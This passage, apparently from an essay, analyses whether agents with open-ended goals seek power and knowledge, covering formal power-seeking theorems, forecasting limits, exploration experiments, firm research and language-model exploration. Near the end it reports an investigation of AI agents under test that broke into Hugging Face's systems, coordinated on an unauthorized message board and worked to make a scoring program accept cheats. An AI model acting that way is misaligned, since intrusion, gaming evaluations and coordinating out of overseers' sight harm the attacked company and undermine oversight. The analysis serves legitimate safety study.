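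Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient. They can treat technology as a resource that makes new actions possible, but the agent already knows what each technology does and how to get it, so it never has to decide whether research that might fail is worth trying. They suggest that agents with limited reasoning might also seek information about logical truths that are hard to compute, but leave this to future work.

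In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) compare which actions are best for different goals in the same environment. An agent moves between a finite number of states, and its goal gives each state a reward. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the best result the agent can get from a state, averaged over many goals.

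Suppose a path forks. On the left is a single place where the agent must stay forever. On the right is a corridor leading to three such places, and the agent can choose one. If a goal gives each place and the corridor an independent reward, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, the chance that going right is optimal is

1/2 + γ/4.

At γ = 0, only the next reward matters, so the two directions are equally likely to be best. The chance that going right is best rises to 62.5 percent at γ = 0.5 and 72.5 percent at γ = 0.9. It approaches 75 percent as γ approaches 1, because three of the four final places are on the right.

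Turner and colleagues prove more general results. One holds at every discount factor, but the options on one side must include an exact copy of those on the other. Another applies to many more environments, but only to an agent that maximizes its average reward over an endless future, which corresponds to γ = 1. They leave open whether optimal choices follow the same pattern when γ is slightly below 1.

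The comparison counts only goals that strictly favour one side, so it can hold even if most goals favour neither. Suppose each of the four final places has a 90 percent chance of satisfying the agent completely and otherwise gives it nothing. For a very patient agent, about 10 percent of such goals favour the right and 0.1 percent favour the left. Goals favouring the right outnumber those favouring the left by more than a hundred to one, although nearly 90 percent of goals favour neither.

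The agent in this model also knows its environment, including which place is which on the right-hand side. If it didn't, it could only pick one of the three at random, and would do no better on average than by going left. More options therefore make knowledge more useful, but the theorems don't determine how much of it an agent should acquire. Turner and colleagues leave environments that the agent can only partly observe to future work. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones, but it is still a theory of power. These results concern resources and options, and don't directly cover acquiring knowledge.

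### The critics and a reply

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad distinguishes three claims about power. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals, the second is that such agents would pursue it, and the third is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the leading arguments for instrumental convergence, formal and informal, fail to establish the third. He says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

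The case for knowledge has similar gaps, and an agent's other values can limit how it learns. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, a language model, which refused on moral grounds. One answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how a far more capable agent would act, but it illustrates that an agent may reject even the fastest way to get knowledge it urgently needs.

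Having many preferences can therefore increase or reduce how much an agent needs to know. *If Anyone Builds It* emphasizes that a single open-ended preference gives an agent a use for more resources, while Thorstad emphasizes that other preferences may restrain how the agent gets them. Which effect is greater depends on whether those other preferences firmly limit the agent's behaviour or only weigh slightly against it.

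Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to earlier criticisms by Thorstad and to those of another philosopher, Gallow. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think that power-seeking is one of them. Tarsney also mentions Sharadin, a more general sceptic. Tarsney agrees with the critics that the existing theorems make strong assumptions about the agent's goals or environment, but thinks the idea behind the theorems is partly right.

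Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. He finds that power is a convergent goal in this setting, but that we often cannot rank the agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. This finding is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

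In his model, free information only adds to the agent's options, as in Good's theorem. A study that uses up steel adds some options and removes others, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the agent's goal. The agent in the tree also knows the probability of every chance event, so it never has to discover a possibility it had not thought of.

### What "almost any goal" could mean

There are infinitely many possible goals, so a claim about most of them depends on how likely each goal is assumed to be. Suppose one door leads to a forest and another to a factory, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A study that reveals this raises the value the agent can expect by half the difference between the values its goal gives to the two places. The table shows what proportion of goals would justify the study, depending on how much value the agent must give up to do it. In the middle column,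 all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. In the last column, each place has a 90 percent chance of satisfying the agent completely and is otherwise worth nothing.

| Price of the study | Goals that justify it if all values are equally likely | Goals that justify it if most places satisfy the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 18% |

At the lowest price, the study is worthwhile for almost all goals in the middle column but for less than a fifth of those in the last column, even though the agent faces the same doors. The result therefore depends on the distribution of goals as well as the price.

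Turner and colleagues partly avoid this problem. They take a goal, consider every way of rearranging its rewards among states, and count how many of the resulting goals favour each option. Rearranging a satiable goal's rewards always gives another satiable goal, so the method can compare satiable goals with one another but can't show whether they are more common than open-ended ones. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the rearranged goals may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify good goals.

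Tarsney treats a random goal as one that favours no outcome in advance, and he rules out no goal completely. These conditions express ignorance about what an agent wants, but many distributions of goals meet both, some with mostly satiable goals and others with mostly open-ended ones.

Without an agreed measure, "almost any goal" might mean that knowledge helps with most of the goals people have thought of, with most rearrangements of each goal, or with most goals that designers and training are likely to produce. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose the world has a million possible states and an agent wants it to stay in its present one. If we rearrange the rewards, only one goal in a million favours the present state, and the rest require the agent to change something. But an engineer who wants a harmless machine might deliberately choose that one.

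## Whether knowledge can guide choices about the distant future

Even an agent with an open-ended goal and a long horizon gains from knowledge only if it can use that knowledge to improve the distant future. The earlier choice between two production methods met this condition by assumption, because the better method kept yielding more paperclips forever. When a decision depends on forecasts of particular events, or has effects that later events may undo, more research may stop helping long before the agent's horizon ends.

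### When errors double

In some systems, a tiny error in measuring the starting conditions soon becomes a large error in the forecast. Suppose the error in a forecast of a storm's position doubles every period, and the forecast is useful until the error reaches 100 kilometres. An agent that locates the storm to within 100 metres can forecast its path for about 10 periods. Halving the initial error to 50 metres adds only one more period. In general, a forecast with initial error ε and tolerable error L stays useful for log₂(L/ε) periods.

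The data a forecast needs grows quickly with its length. If the agent reduces the error by averaging independent readings, it needs four times as many readings to halve it. Halving the error extends the forecast by one period, so ten more periods take about a million times as many readings.

In the table, one reading leaves an error equal to the tolerable limit, so a forecast of T periods takes 4ᵀ readings. Each reading uses one paperclip, and the agent gains a fixed number of paperclips for every period it can forecast.

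| Paperclips gained per period forecast | Best length of forecast | Readings | Readings as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 periods | 1,024 | 20% |
| 1 million | 10 periods | 1 million | 10% |
| 1 billion | 15 periods | 1.1 billion | 7% |

When a million times as much is at stake, the agent gathers about a million times as much data but can predict only three times as far ahead. An agent can therefore know almost as little about the distant future after a large research effort as after a small one.

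Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the table's disks. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk. Measuring the ball's initial position a hundred times more precisely would extend the prediction by fewer than three bounces.

How far ahead this limit lies depends on how fast errors grow. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), nobody can predict the weather more than about 10 days ahead, and chaos in neurons typically makes prediction impossible in less than a second. The slow movement of rock in the Earth's mantle may also be chaotic, but errors there probably take at least 100,000 years to grow much. Chaos that slow would matter to an agent that plans for a billion years, but it doesn't matter to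 a human planner.

Averages often stay predictable for longer than particular events. An agent can't know whether it will snow on a given day next year, but it can use past records to decide how much snow a factory roof should bear. AI Impacts notes that at long range, historical averages predict the weather better than a detailed model of the atmosphere.

### Does intelligence help less at long range?

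The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), apply similar reasoning to long-term planning. They assume that in complex situations, uncertainty that nobody can remove grows the further ahead one looks. The advantage of a planner who can process more information therefore shrinks over longer horizons, until even the best methods predict no better than simple rules of thumb.

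The storm example shows how this could happen. A forecaster whose initial error is a thousand times smaller can predict about 10 periods further ahead. If one forecaster can predict 10 periods ahead and the other 20, both can predict period 5, only the better one can predict period 15, and neither can predict period 50.

Barak and Edelman also assume people will have help from AI systems with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, whose results people can judge on their own merits. They conclude that AI will be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive, and that an AI with long-term plans would probably have no great advantage over people with such help.

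Barak and Edelman draw part of their evidence from cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, economists 1.0, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85, although they earned three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman infer that decisions with longer horizons depend less on the ability to process information.

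The same data give some reason to doubt this. Heads of the smallest companies scored 0.4 and those of medium-sized ones 0.6, so scores rise with company size. Companies may also choose leaders partly for charisma or experience, which would lower the leaders' average test score even if intelligence always helped. In reply to critics, Edelman agreed that the comparison might be the weakest part of the essay and added that good evidence about intelligence and long-term strategy is very hard to find.

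In the LessWrong discussion of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Vanessa Kosoy objected that chaos erases information about the starting point only in systems that settle into a stable pattern. Technology and economic output have kept growing instead, which leaves room for a better planner to gain an advantage. Barak answered that a fairly simple rule can capture the predictable part of such trends, and that the rest is noise. But a simple rule may be hard to discover, a point AI Impacts makes about rules of thumb in general. AI Impacts also thinks the benefit of extra intelligence shrinks over long horizons but doesn't come close to zero.

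Some of the essay's remarks about AI describe the field as it was in 2022. Barak and Edelman wrote that training by reward had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, and warned that the training signal might weaken exponentially as tasks took more steps. METR has since measured the length of tasks that AI models complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, lists 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and over 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered recent figures by up to a fifth. In May, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and said that it cannot reliably measure anything longer with its tasks.

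These figures show that models can now complete much longer tasks, so training difficulty has been less of an obstacle than the essay might suggest. The figures don't test the essay's claim about forecasting. METR's tasks are mostly software problems whose results evaluators can check at the end, so they are short-term goals by Barak and Edelman's definition, however many hours they take. A model could do a month of programming without being able to predict who will use the program in ten years.

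### Effects that later events undo

An agent may correctly predict the effect of a choice and still achieve little, because something later undoes that effect. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Tarsney models this problem for people who want to improve the far future. He compares two ways of spending a million dollars. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, while research on pandemics would slightly lower the chance of a catastrophe that ends civilization.

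Preventing a catastrophe that would destroy civilization makes a difference only until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which the state of the world no longer depends on whether the effort succeeded. For example, another catastrophe might destroy civilization anyway, or, if the first had happened, a new intelligent species might eventually have evolved and built its own civilization.

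If such events have a constant probability r each year, the chance that the effort still matters after t years is (1 − r)ᵗ. An agent with a discount factor of 1 − r would give year t the same weight. Suppose research shows an agent how to make 10 more paperclips a year, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that something undoes the change. The research is then worth 1,000 paperclips to a perfectly patient agent. A finding that expires at the same rate would be worth as much, though here the finding may still be true after its effect has gone.

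The rate matters even more when the stakes grow. In one version of Tarsney's model, civilization spreads through space, and the resources it can reach grow roughly with the cube of time. If this expansion began at once, the expected total would be proportional to

∫ t³e^(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴.

Reducing r to a tenth then multiplies the value of a lasting change by 10,000, compared with 10 when the stakes stay constant.

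In this version, Tarsney finds that the pandemic research has the higher expected value if r is below about 0.0135 percent, or 1 in 7,400 a year. He assumes that the million dollars raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. The astronomer Martin Rees, whose estimate is the most pessimistic academic one Tarsney knows of, gives humanity an even chance of surviving a century. That implies a yearly risk of about 0.69 percent, some fifty times the threshold. But Rees was estimating near-term risk, whereas r applies only after the next thousand years.

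Nobody knows r, and a small chance that it is very low can dominate the calculation. Suppose an agent assigns a 99 percent probability to r being 1 percent and a 1 percent probability to r being 0.001 percent. Even if the stakes stay constant, an effect that adds one paperclip a year has an expected total of about 1,100 paperclips, and 1,000 of these come from the unlikely case. If the stakes grow with the cube of time, almost all of the expected value comes from that case. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future is fairly robust for people who maximize expected value, but that on some plausible views it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous gains.

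An agent's discount factor is part of its goal, but r depends partly on what the agent knows. Tarsney thinks people lack knowledge more than power. Someone who knew the exact probability of every consequence could write a book of instructions for the world's most important people, and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow it. Such knowledge would be extremely valuable, but the record of forecasting gives little reason to think people can get it. Tarsney cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that expert political forecasts became less accurate within five years, falling towards chance but staying above it. Tarsney knows of no comparable data on forecasts of more than a century.

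### Correcting errors instead of predicting them

An agent often doesn't need a long forecast because it can respond to events as they happen. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a forecast of when someone will open a window.

Suppose errors in a furnace's temperature double every period, as in the storm example, and the agent wants to keep them within a limit for 100 periods. If it had to set every adjustment in advance, it would need about 4¹⁰⁰ readings, or 10⁶⁰. If it can measure and correct the temperature every period, it only has to forecast one period at a time. Each forecast takes four readings, so 400 are enough. The data it needs then grow in proportion to the number of periods instead of exponentially.

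Delay makes correction harder. If adjustments take ten periods to work, each one requires a ten-period forecast and about a million readings. In the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a commenter replying to Heninger says that fast control can make up for poor predictions and weak interventions, and vice versa. The commenter gives the example of fusion reactors, where simple but very fast controllers hold a plasma that would otherwise disperse in milliseconds.

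Heninger himself observes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that returns it to them. According to another reply, some can keep a ball in play for days. Similarly, a commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a capable system would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

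Revising a plan along the way weakens the conclusion that Barak and Edelman draw from the limits of forecasting. Seeing 20 periods ahead instead of 10 helps an agent little if it makes a single plan for the next thousand periods, but it may help at every step if the agent keeps revising its plan. The advantage then lasts as long as the agent can keep observing and acting.

Feedback doesn't help when the agent cannot act in time or cannot reverse a mistake. An agent in the home galaxy cannot steer, day to day, a colony millions of light years away, so the colony needs its own instruments and rules for using them. Feedback also doesn't help much against a rival who can win with the first attack. The agent also has to know what its adjustments do, since a thermostat wired backwards would make a cold room colder.

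### Making effects last

An agent can also use control to lower Tarsney's r. Tarsney suggests that good institutions may last if their constitutions are strong enough to resist temporary rulers and flexible enough to adapt. The right ideas and traditions may also preserve values, as they have in long-lived religions. He doubts that people know enough about societies to design such arrangements reliably.

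Machines that copy themselves could make an effect last with less knowledge of society. Suppose a factory carries out the agent's policy and has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. One such factory lasts about 100 years on average. If there are three that fail independently, and any survivor rebuilds the others at the end of the year, the policy ends only when all three fail in the same year. The chance of that is one in a million each year, so the policy lasts about a million years on average. A finding that makes 10 more paperclips a year is then worth 10 million paperclips to a perfectly patient agent, instead of 1,000.

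More copies cannot protect against something that destroys them all at once, such as a rival or a flaw in the instructions they share. If the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 each year, the same finding is worth no more than 100,000 paperclips, even with a billion factories. The agent then gains more by studying shared dangers than by building more copies.

An effect isn't valuable just because it lasts a long time. Tarsney points out that a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground would probably still be there in a million years, but hardly anyone would care.

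### Knowledge that stays useful

Knowledge of physical laws stays accurate over time, even when chaos prevents an agent from using it to predict specific outcomes. An agent can know exactly how a pinball bounces and still be unable to say where it will be after 12 bounces. Techniques also keep working, although better ones may replace them, and few better ones would be left to find at technological maturity. Averages and rules of thumb last until the conditions behind them change.

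Facts about the present state of a chaotic system are useful only for a short time. An agent may have reason to measure the weather every day for a billion years, but it has no reason to collect today's measurements to predict the weather in a thousand years. Knowledge of a rival's plans must also be kept up to date. A long horizon therefore increases the value of knowing how to measure the weather or watch a rival much more than the value of any single observation.

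A decision the agent cannot correct still requires a long forecast, but the agent can sometimes make the forecast easier. For example, an agent launching a probe cannot predict every planet the probe will find, but it can give the probe several copies of its instructions to compare regularly, so that damage to one copy doesn't spread. The agent then needs to know how the probe will respond to different kinds of planet, which it can study at home, but it doesn't need to know which planet the probe will reach first.

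## What people, firms and AI systems do

The behaviour of people, firms and AI systems can show whether they respond to a longer horizon or larger stakes in the direction the models predict, and roughly how strongly. It can't prove or refute a rule for how much an ideal agent should give up to gain knowledge, because they are not ideal agents and don't have a single goal.

Psychologists can isolate the effect of the horizon by changing only how many choices a person has left, though they can do this only over a handful of choices. Firms differ enormously in size, and some of their projects take decades, but nobody assigns sizes to firms at random, and competition and patent law also affect what they do. AI systems are closest to the agents Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. A researcher can run the same system many times under different conditions, but its behaviour may depend more on its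 training than on the goal in its instructions.

### One choice left or six

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, studied exploration with a game called the Horizon Task. Participants play two slot machines, one of which pays more points on average. Each machine's payouts vary around its average with a standard deviation of 8 points. For the first four plays, participants are told which machine to use. In some games they play one machine once and the other three times, so they know less about the machine they played once. In others they play each machine twice. They then get either one free choice or six.

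The researchers look only at the first free choice. If it is also the last, information is useless, and a participant who picks the less familiar machine must have some other reason, such as a taste for uncertainty. If five more choices follow, the same pick also provides information the participant can use later. The researchers therefore measure directed exploration, which means exploring in order to learn, by how much more often participants pick the less familiar machine in long games than in short ones. People may also explore by accident, because they choose less consistently. The researchers measure this random exploration in the games with two plays of each machine, by how much more often participants pick the machine with the lower average when they have six choices left than when they have one.

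We can roughly calculate what a good player would do by assuming the player knows only the results of the first four plays, makes one free choice, and then sticks with whichever machine looks better. With one choice left, the player should pick the machine with the higher average so far. With two left, the player should pick the less familiar machine unless its average is more than about 1.3 points lower. With six left, the limit is about 3.9 points.

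Wilson and colleagues concluded that people explore both by seeking information and by varying their choices, and that they can control how much they do each. The experiment supports the basic prediction about horizons, because only the number of remaining choices changes, not the machines or the player. It doesn't show how much more people would explore with a thousand choices left.

In *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (2020), Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues gave the same task to 82 students at the University of Arizona.

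| First free choice | One choice left | Six choices left |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the less familiar machine | 51.5% | 54.9% |
| Picked the machine with the lower average, after two plays of each | 28.8% | 35.5% |

The second increase is statistically clear, but the first is not (p = 0.084). In the longer games, 47 of the 82 students picked the less familiar machine more often, compared with about 41 expected if the horizon had no effect. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues call this a trend and say it fits the pattern in their earlier studies. Even so, the evidence that a longer horizon made these students choose less consistently is clearer than the evidence that it made them seek out what they didn't know. Random choices produce some information, but many go to machines that a player already has good reason to avoid.

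### Do impatient people explore less?

Sadeghiyeh and colleagues also measured how much each student discounted the future. They asked 27 questions such as whether the student would prefer $55 today or $75 in 61 days. They then assumed that a student values an amount A after a delay of D days at

A/(1 + kD),

where a larger k means more impatience. Someone who finds the two offers equally attractive has a k of about 0.006. The average in the sample was about 0.03, which makes $75 in 61 days worth only about $26 today.

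Students who discounted more showed less directed exploration, with a correlation of −0.30, which accounts for about 9 percent of the variation between students. This is poor support for the theory because the correlation comes from the games with one choice left. In theory, patience should make no difference in those games, and impatient people should pick the less familiar machine less often when they have six choices left. The students' impatience had no relation to their picks with six choices left (a correlation of −0.01), but with one choice left, the more impatient students picked the less familiar machine more often (0.35). Directed exploration is the increase in these picks when more choices are left. Theirs was low because they already favored the less familiar machine when they had no later choices in which to use the information.

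Sadeghiyeh and colleagues suggest that impatient people may also take more risks, which in the long games would hide a weaker interest in information. The researchers did not measure attitudes to risk, so this explanation remains a guess.

The short length of a game is another, simpler reason to doubt that the two measures should be related at all. A game has at most ten plays. With a k of 0.03 per day, a delay of one minute lowers the value of a reward by about 0.002 percent, so even a very impatient student has almost no reason to discount the last play. How someone feels about waiting two months for money may not predict much about how they treat the next five plays of a game.

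The formula for k also describes a kind of impatience that a constant discount factor leaves out. Suppose a student with average impatience could, a year from now, do research that takes $55 worth of effort and brings in $75 after another 61 days. Today, the student discounts the effort to about $4.60 and the reward to about $5.40, and so plans to do the research. A year later, the effort counts as $55 and the reward as $26, so the student drops it. An agent with a constant discount factor never changes its mind in this way. People who discount like these students may therefore do less research than they intend, unless they can commit in advance.

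### Why large firms get less from each research dollar

In the Horizon Task, a discovery helps with at most five later choices. Firms give some evidence about what happens when a discovery has many more uses. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, start from numerous studies that found that, within industries, larger firms are more likely to do research and spend more on it, but get less out of each research dollar. Many economists had taken this to mean that size is no advantage in research.

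Cohen and Klepper argue the opposite. A large firm can spread the cost of a discovery over more output, so it has reason to pay for research that a small firm would reject. These extra projects are less productive, so they lower the average productivity of the firm's research.

Suppose the first $1,000 of research achieves nothing, and each doubling of research spending after that cuts the cost of making a unit by about 3.5 cents. If a firm sells q units and has spent R dollars on research, the next dollar saves it 0.05q/R dollars. The firm should stop when that saving falls to one dollar, which happens when it has spent 5 cents per unit sold.

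| Units sold | Research spending | Cut in unit cost | Cut in unit cost per $1,000 of research | Total saving per research dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $5,000 | 8 cents | 1.6 cents | $1.61 |
| 1 million | $50,000 | 20 cents | 0.4 cents | $3.91 |
| 10 million | $500,000 | 31 cents | 0.06 cents | $6.21 |

The largest firm's research produces the least technical progress per dollar, about a twenty-sixth as much as the smallest firm's. But each dollar saves the largest firm almost four times as much money as it saves the smallest, because the improvement applies to a hundred times as many units. If every unit sells for a dollar, all three firms spend 5 percent of their sales on research.

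A firm that sells fewer than about 54,000 units should do no research, because the savings wouldn't cover the cost. Cohen, Levin and Mowery (1987), in *Firm Size and R&D Intensity*, found a similar pattern in US Federal Trade Commission data on separate lines of business. Size affected whether a business unit did any research, but among those that did, larger units did not spend a larger share of their sales on it. The sizes of the unit and its parent firm together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the share spent on research.

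Larger firms do more research, but the share they spend on it stays about the same. In the models of evidence, the share usually fell as the stakes rose, because the agent had only one question to answer. A firm can keep looking for new improvements, though not forever, since a unit that costs a dollar can't become more than a dollar cheaper to make. In the example, a firm would reach that limit at about 10 trillion units. Real firms are nowhere near this size, so their constant share is weak evidence of what an agent with a galaxy of factories would do.

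The comparison also has weaknesses within the range of firm sizes that exist. Good research helps firms grow, so some firms may be large because they did a lot of research, rather than the reverse. The example assumes that a firm can use a discovery only in its own products. If firms could license their discoveries to others for their full value, a small firm would have as much reason to do research as a large one.

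### Research that takes longer to pay off

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, use cancer drugs to examine how delay affects research. To get a cancer drug approved in the United States, a company usually has to show that patients who take it live longer. A trial can show this quickly if most patients would otherwise die within months, but it takes much longer if most would live for many years anyway. Budish and colleagues give the example of two prostate cancer trials. A private company paid for a 3-year trial on cancer that had spread through the body, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial on cancer that had not spread.

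Budish and colleagues counted trials between 1973 and 2011 for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. There were 8.7 percent fewer trials when the five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher. Nearly 12,000 trials accepted patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10 percent of whom survive five years. Just over 6,000 accepted patients with localized cancer, about 70 percent of whom survive that long. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

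This pattern alone doesn't show that delay discourages research, because early cancers might offer fewer promising ideas or less profit. Blood cancers provide a check because regulators often accept blood counts and bone marrow tests as evidence that a drug works, so researchers don't have to wait for survival results. Budish and colleagues found that blood cancers with higher survival rates didn't tend to have fewer trials. Among the deadliest cancers, for which survival results come quickly anyway, blood cancers attracted about as many trials as other cancers. From this comparison, they roughly estimate that each additional year before a drug reaches the market reduces research by 7 to 23 percent.

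That figure is not a discount rate. An additional year makes every project slightly less valuable, but the number that firms abandon depends on how many were barely worthwhile to begin with.

A patient funder would also prefer quick results to slow ones, other things being equal. To test whether private firms avoid delay more than they should, Budish and colleagues compared them with public funders. When patients' five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6 percent fewer public trials and about 13 percent fewer private ones. Of the roughly 120 trials with a known funder that lasted more than 20 years, essentially all were publicly funded. The records don't name a funder for about half of all trials, but Budish and colleagues see no reason why this missing information should depend on how long patients live.

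Firms might avoid slow research because they are more impatient than society as a whole, or because of patent law. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file before trials begin, so a drug that spends 15 years in trials has only 5 years of protection left. After that, competitors can copy it, and even a patient firm gains little from later sales.

The model separates these causes by comparing two totals: the years in which the firm can expect monopoly profits from the drug, weighted by the firm's discount factor, and the years in which the drug is useful, weighted by society's. The table gives the first total as a percentage of the second, using a yearly discount factor of 0.95 for society and 0.9 for the impatient firm.

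| | Trials take 3 years | Trials take 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Firm as patient as society, 20-year patent | 58% | 23% |
| Impatient firm, patent that never expires | 43% | 22% |
| Impatient firm, 20-year patent | 35% | 9% |

Either cause alone makes slow research much less attractive to the firm than to society, and the two together have a larger effect. Knowing only that firms avoid long trials is not enough to tell which row describes them, so Budish and colleagues say that their results do not show which cause matters more. A change in the law might show this. If patents lasted 20 years from the day a drug went on sale, the patient firm's figure would be 64 percent for both drugs, while the impatient firm's would still fall from 37 percent for one drug to 20 percent for the other.

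A patent limits how long a company benefits from its discovery, even if its managers care about the next thousand years. An agent that owned everything could keep the benefits of its discoveries indefinitely, so only its own impatience would deter it from slow research. It might therefore avoid such research less than the evidence on cancer drugs suggests.

Budish and colleagues also describe research that speeds up other research. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, found that high blood pressure and high LDL cholesterol greatly increase the risk of heart disease. Later trials helped confirm this, and regulators began approving heart drugs that improved these measures, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer. An impatient company could then develop drugs it would otherwise have ignored. But no company had much reason to fund the original study,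 because most of the benefit went to others. For a single far-sighted agent, faster ways to measure success might be among the first things worth looking for, since they would shorten much of the research that followed.

### Language models that settle too early

Large language models now act as agents that choose between options and receive the results, so researchers can test them with the same problems they use to test people. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used tic-tac-toe and bandit problems, some of which gave the model information about its situation before each choice, to examine three common failures. The first is greediness, which means settling too soon on the option that has looked best so far. The second is frequency bias, which means repeating whatever action has come up most often, even if its reward is low. The third is a gap between knowing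 and doing, where a model fails to act on knowledge it has.

Exploring too little and failing to respond to the horizon are separate problems. A completely greedy agent makes the same first choice whether it has one turn or a thousand. But an agent can also explore a great deal without considering how much time remains. An example is ε-greedy, a standard method that Schmied and colleagues also studied. The agent usually picks the option that looks best, but with a fixed probability ε it picks at random. If ε is 10 percent, it makes about 100 random choices out of a thousand and 100,000 out of a million. It has the same 10 percent chance of choosing at random on its last turn, when it can no longer use what it learns.

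This agent's research share is always 10 percent, for reasons unrelated to its goal. An agent that took account of its horizon would explore early and then stop, like the one with 100 periods to live that tried method B at most 14 times. To tell these agents apart, a researcher has to vary the number of choices and record both when and how often the agent explores.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the models on reasoning the models had written themselves. The models explored more afterward, and the gap between knowing and doing narrowed. How much a model explores can therefore change even when the task stays the same. A model may explore very little because of how it was trained, so its lack of exploration doesn't show that its goal requires little knowledge.

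The paper dates from April 2025, and AI agents have since become able to complete much longer tasks, so its findings may not apply to current models. The failures it describes still matter for designing tests. In the Horizon Task, for example, a model with frequency bias would tend to pick the machine it had already played three times, which could look like a lack of interest in information. Comparing games with one choice left and games with six would reveal the bias, because a fixed habit should affect both equally.

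### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the attack for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done and why. The agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorized.

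Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that about 1,200 agents running in separate environments used the board. Within four hours, they had found a general way to cheat on their evaluation. They then spent days researching together how to make the scoring program accept the cheats. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR inferred that the agents wanted to understand how the scoring program worked.

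If that is right, the agents sought a great deal of knowledge for what looks like a narrow goal with a short horizon, a good score on one evaluation. Knowing how to get that score is of little use once the evaluation is over. Yet the result is consistent with the models. If an agent already has a way to cheat but doesn't know whether the scorer will accept it, learning about the scorer may be the most useful thing it can do. Similarly, a machine that had one week to prove the Riemann hypothesis would spend the whole week on research.

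The knowledge was also mostly strategic. The agents were studying how someone else's program would evaluate them, and much of what they learned would become useless if OpenAI changed the program. The incident shows that agents with short horizons can still do research, but not that they would pursue science in general.

Whether the agents had this goal is also uncertain. They may have been repeating behaviour that had earned rewards in training, whether or not it helped them here. Some may have joined a project because other agents on the board were already working on it. The investigators had to infer motives from records, and noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined had been spoofed. Even in a genuine transcript, an agent's account of its own reasons is uncertain evidence.

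Whatever the agents' motive, a single incident can't show how this behaviour changes with the horizon. They might have done the same research whether the evaluation lasted another hour or another year, or they might have done far more with a year. Investigators also chose this case because it was so extreme, so it doesn't show how often agents in similar evaluations behave this way.

The stakes are just as hard to work out, because they depend on what each agent cared about. When 1,200 agents share their findings, one discovery can help all of them, much as one improved method helps a thousand factories. The stakes were therefore about 1,200 times as large as for a single agent if each agent cared about the whole group's success. If each cared only about its own score, the stakes were small, and the agents could do a lot of research only because there were so many of them to share the work.

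### An experiment that would separate horizon, stakes and goal

None of this evidence comes from varying the horizon, the stakes and the goal separately in the same agent. The Horizon Task varies only the horizon. Comparisons between firms vary the stakes, but the firms also differ in many other ways. The Hugging Face agents had one evaluation, and nobody reran it with a different goal.

Experimenters can run a more complete experiment on an AI agent. The agent could face the earlier permanent choice between method A, which yields 100 paperclips a period, and method B, which is equally likely to yield 80 or 130. Before the agent chooses, the experimenter offers to reveal B's yield in exchange for some paperclips, and raises the number in repeated runs until the agent refuses. The table shows the most paperclips that an agent should give up if it doesn't discount the future.

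| Goal and possible yields | 1 period, 1 factory | 10 periods, 1 factory | 1 period, 10 factories | 10 periods, 10 factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible, B yields 80 or 130 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| At least 100 a period from each factory, B yields 80 or 130 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
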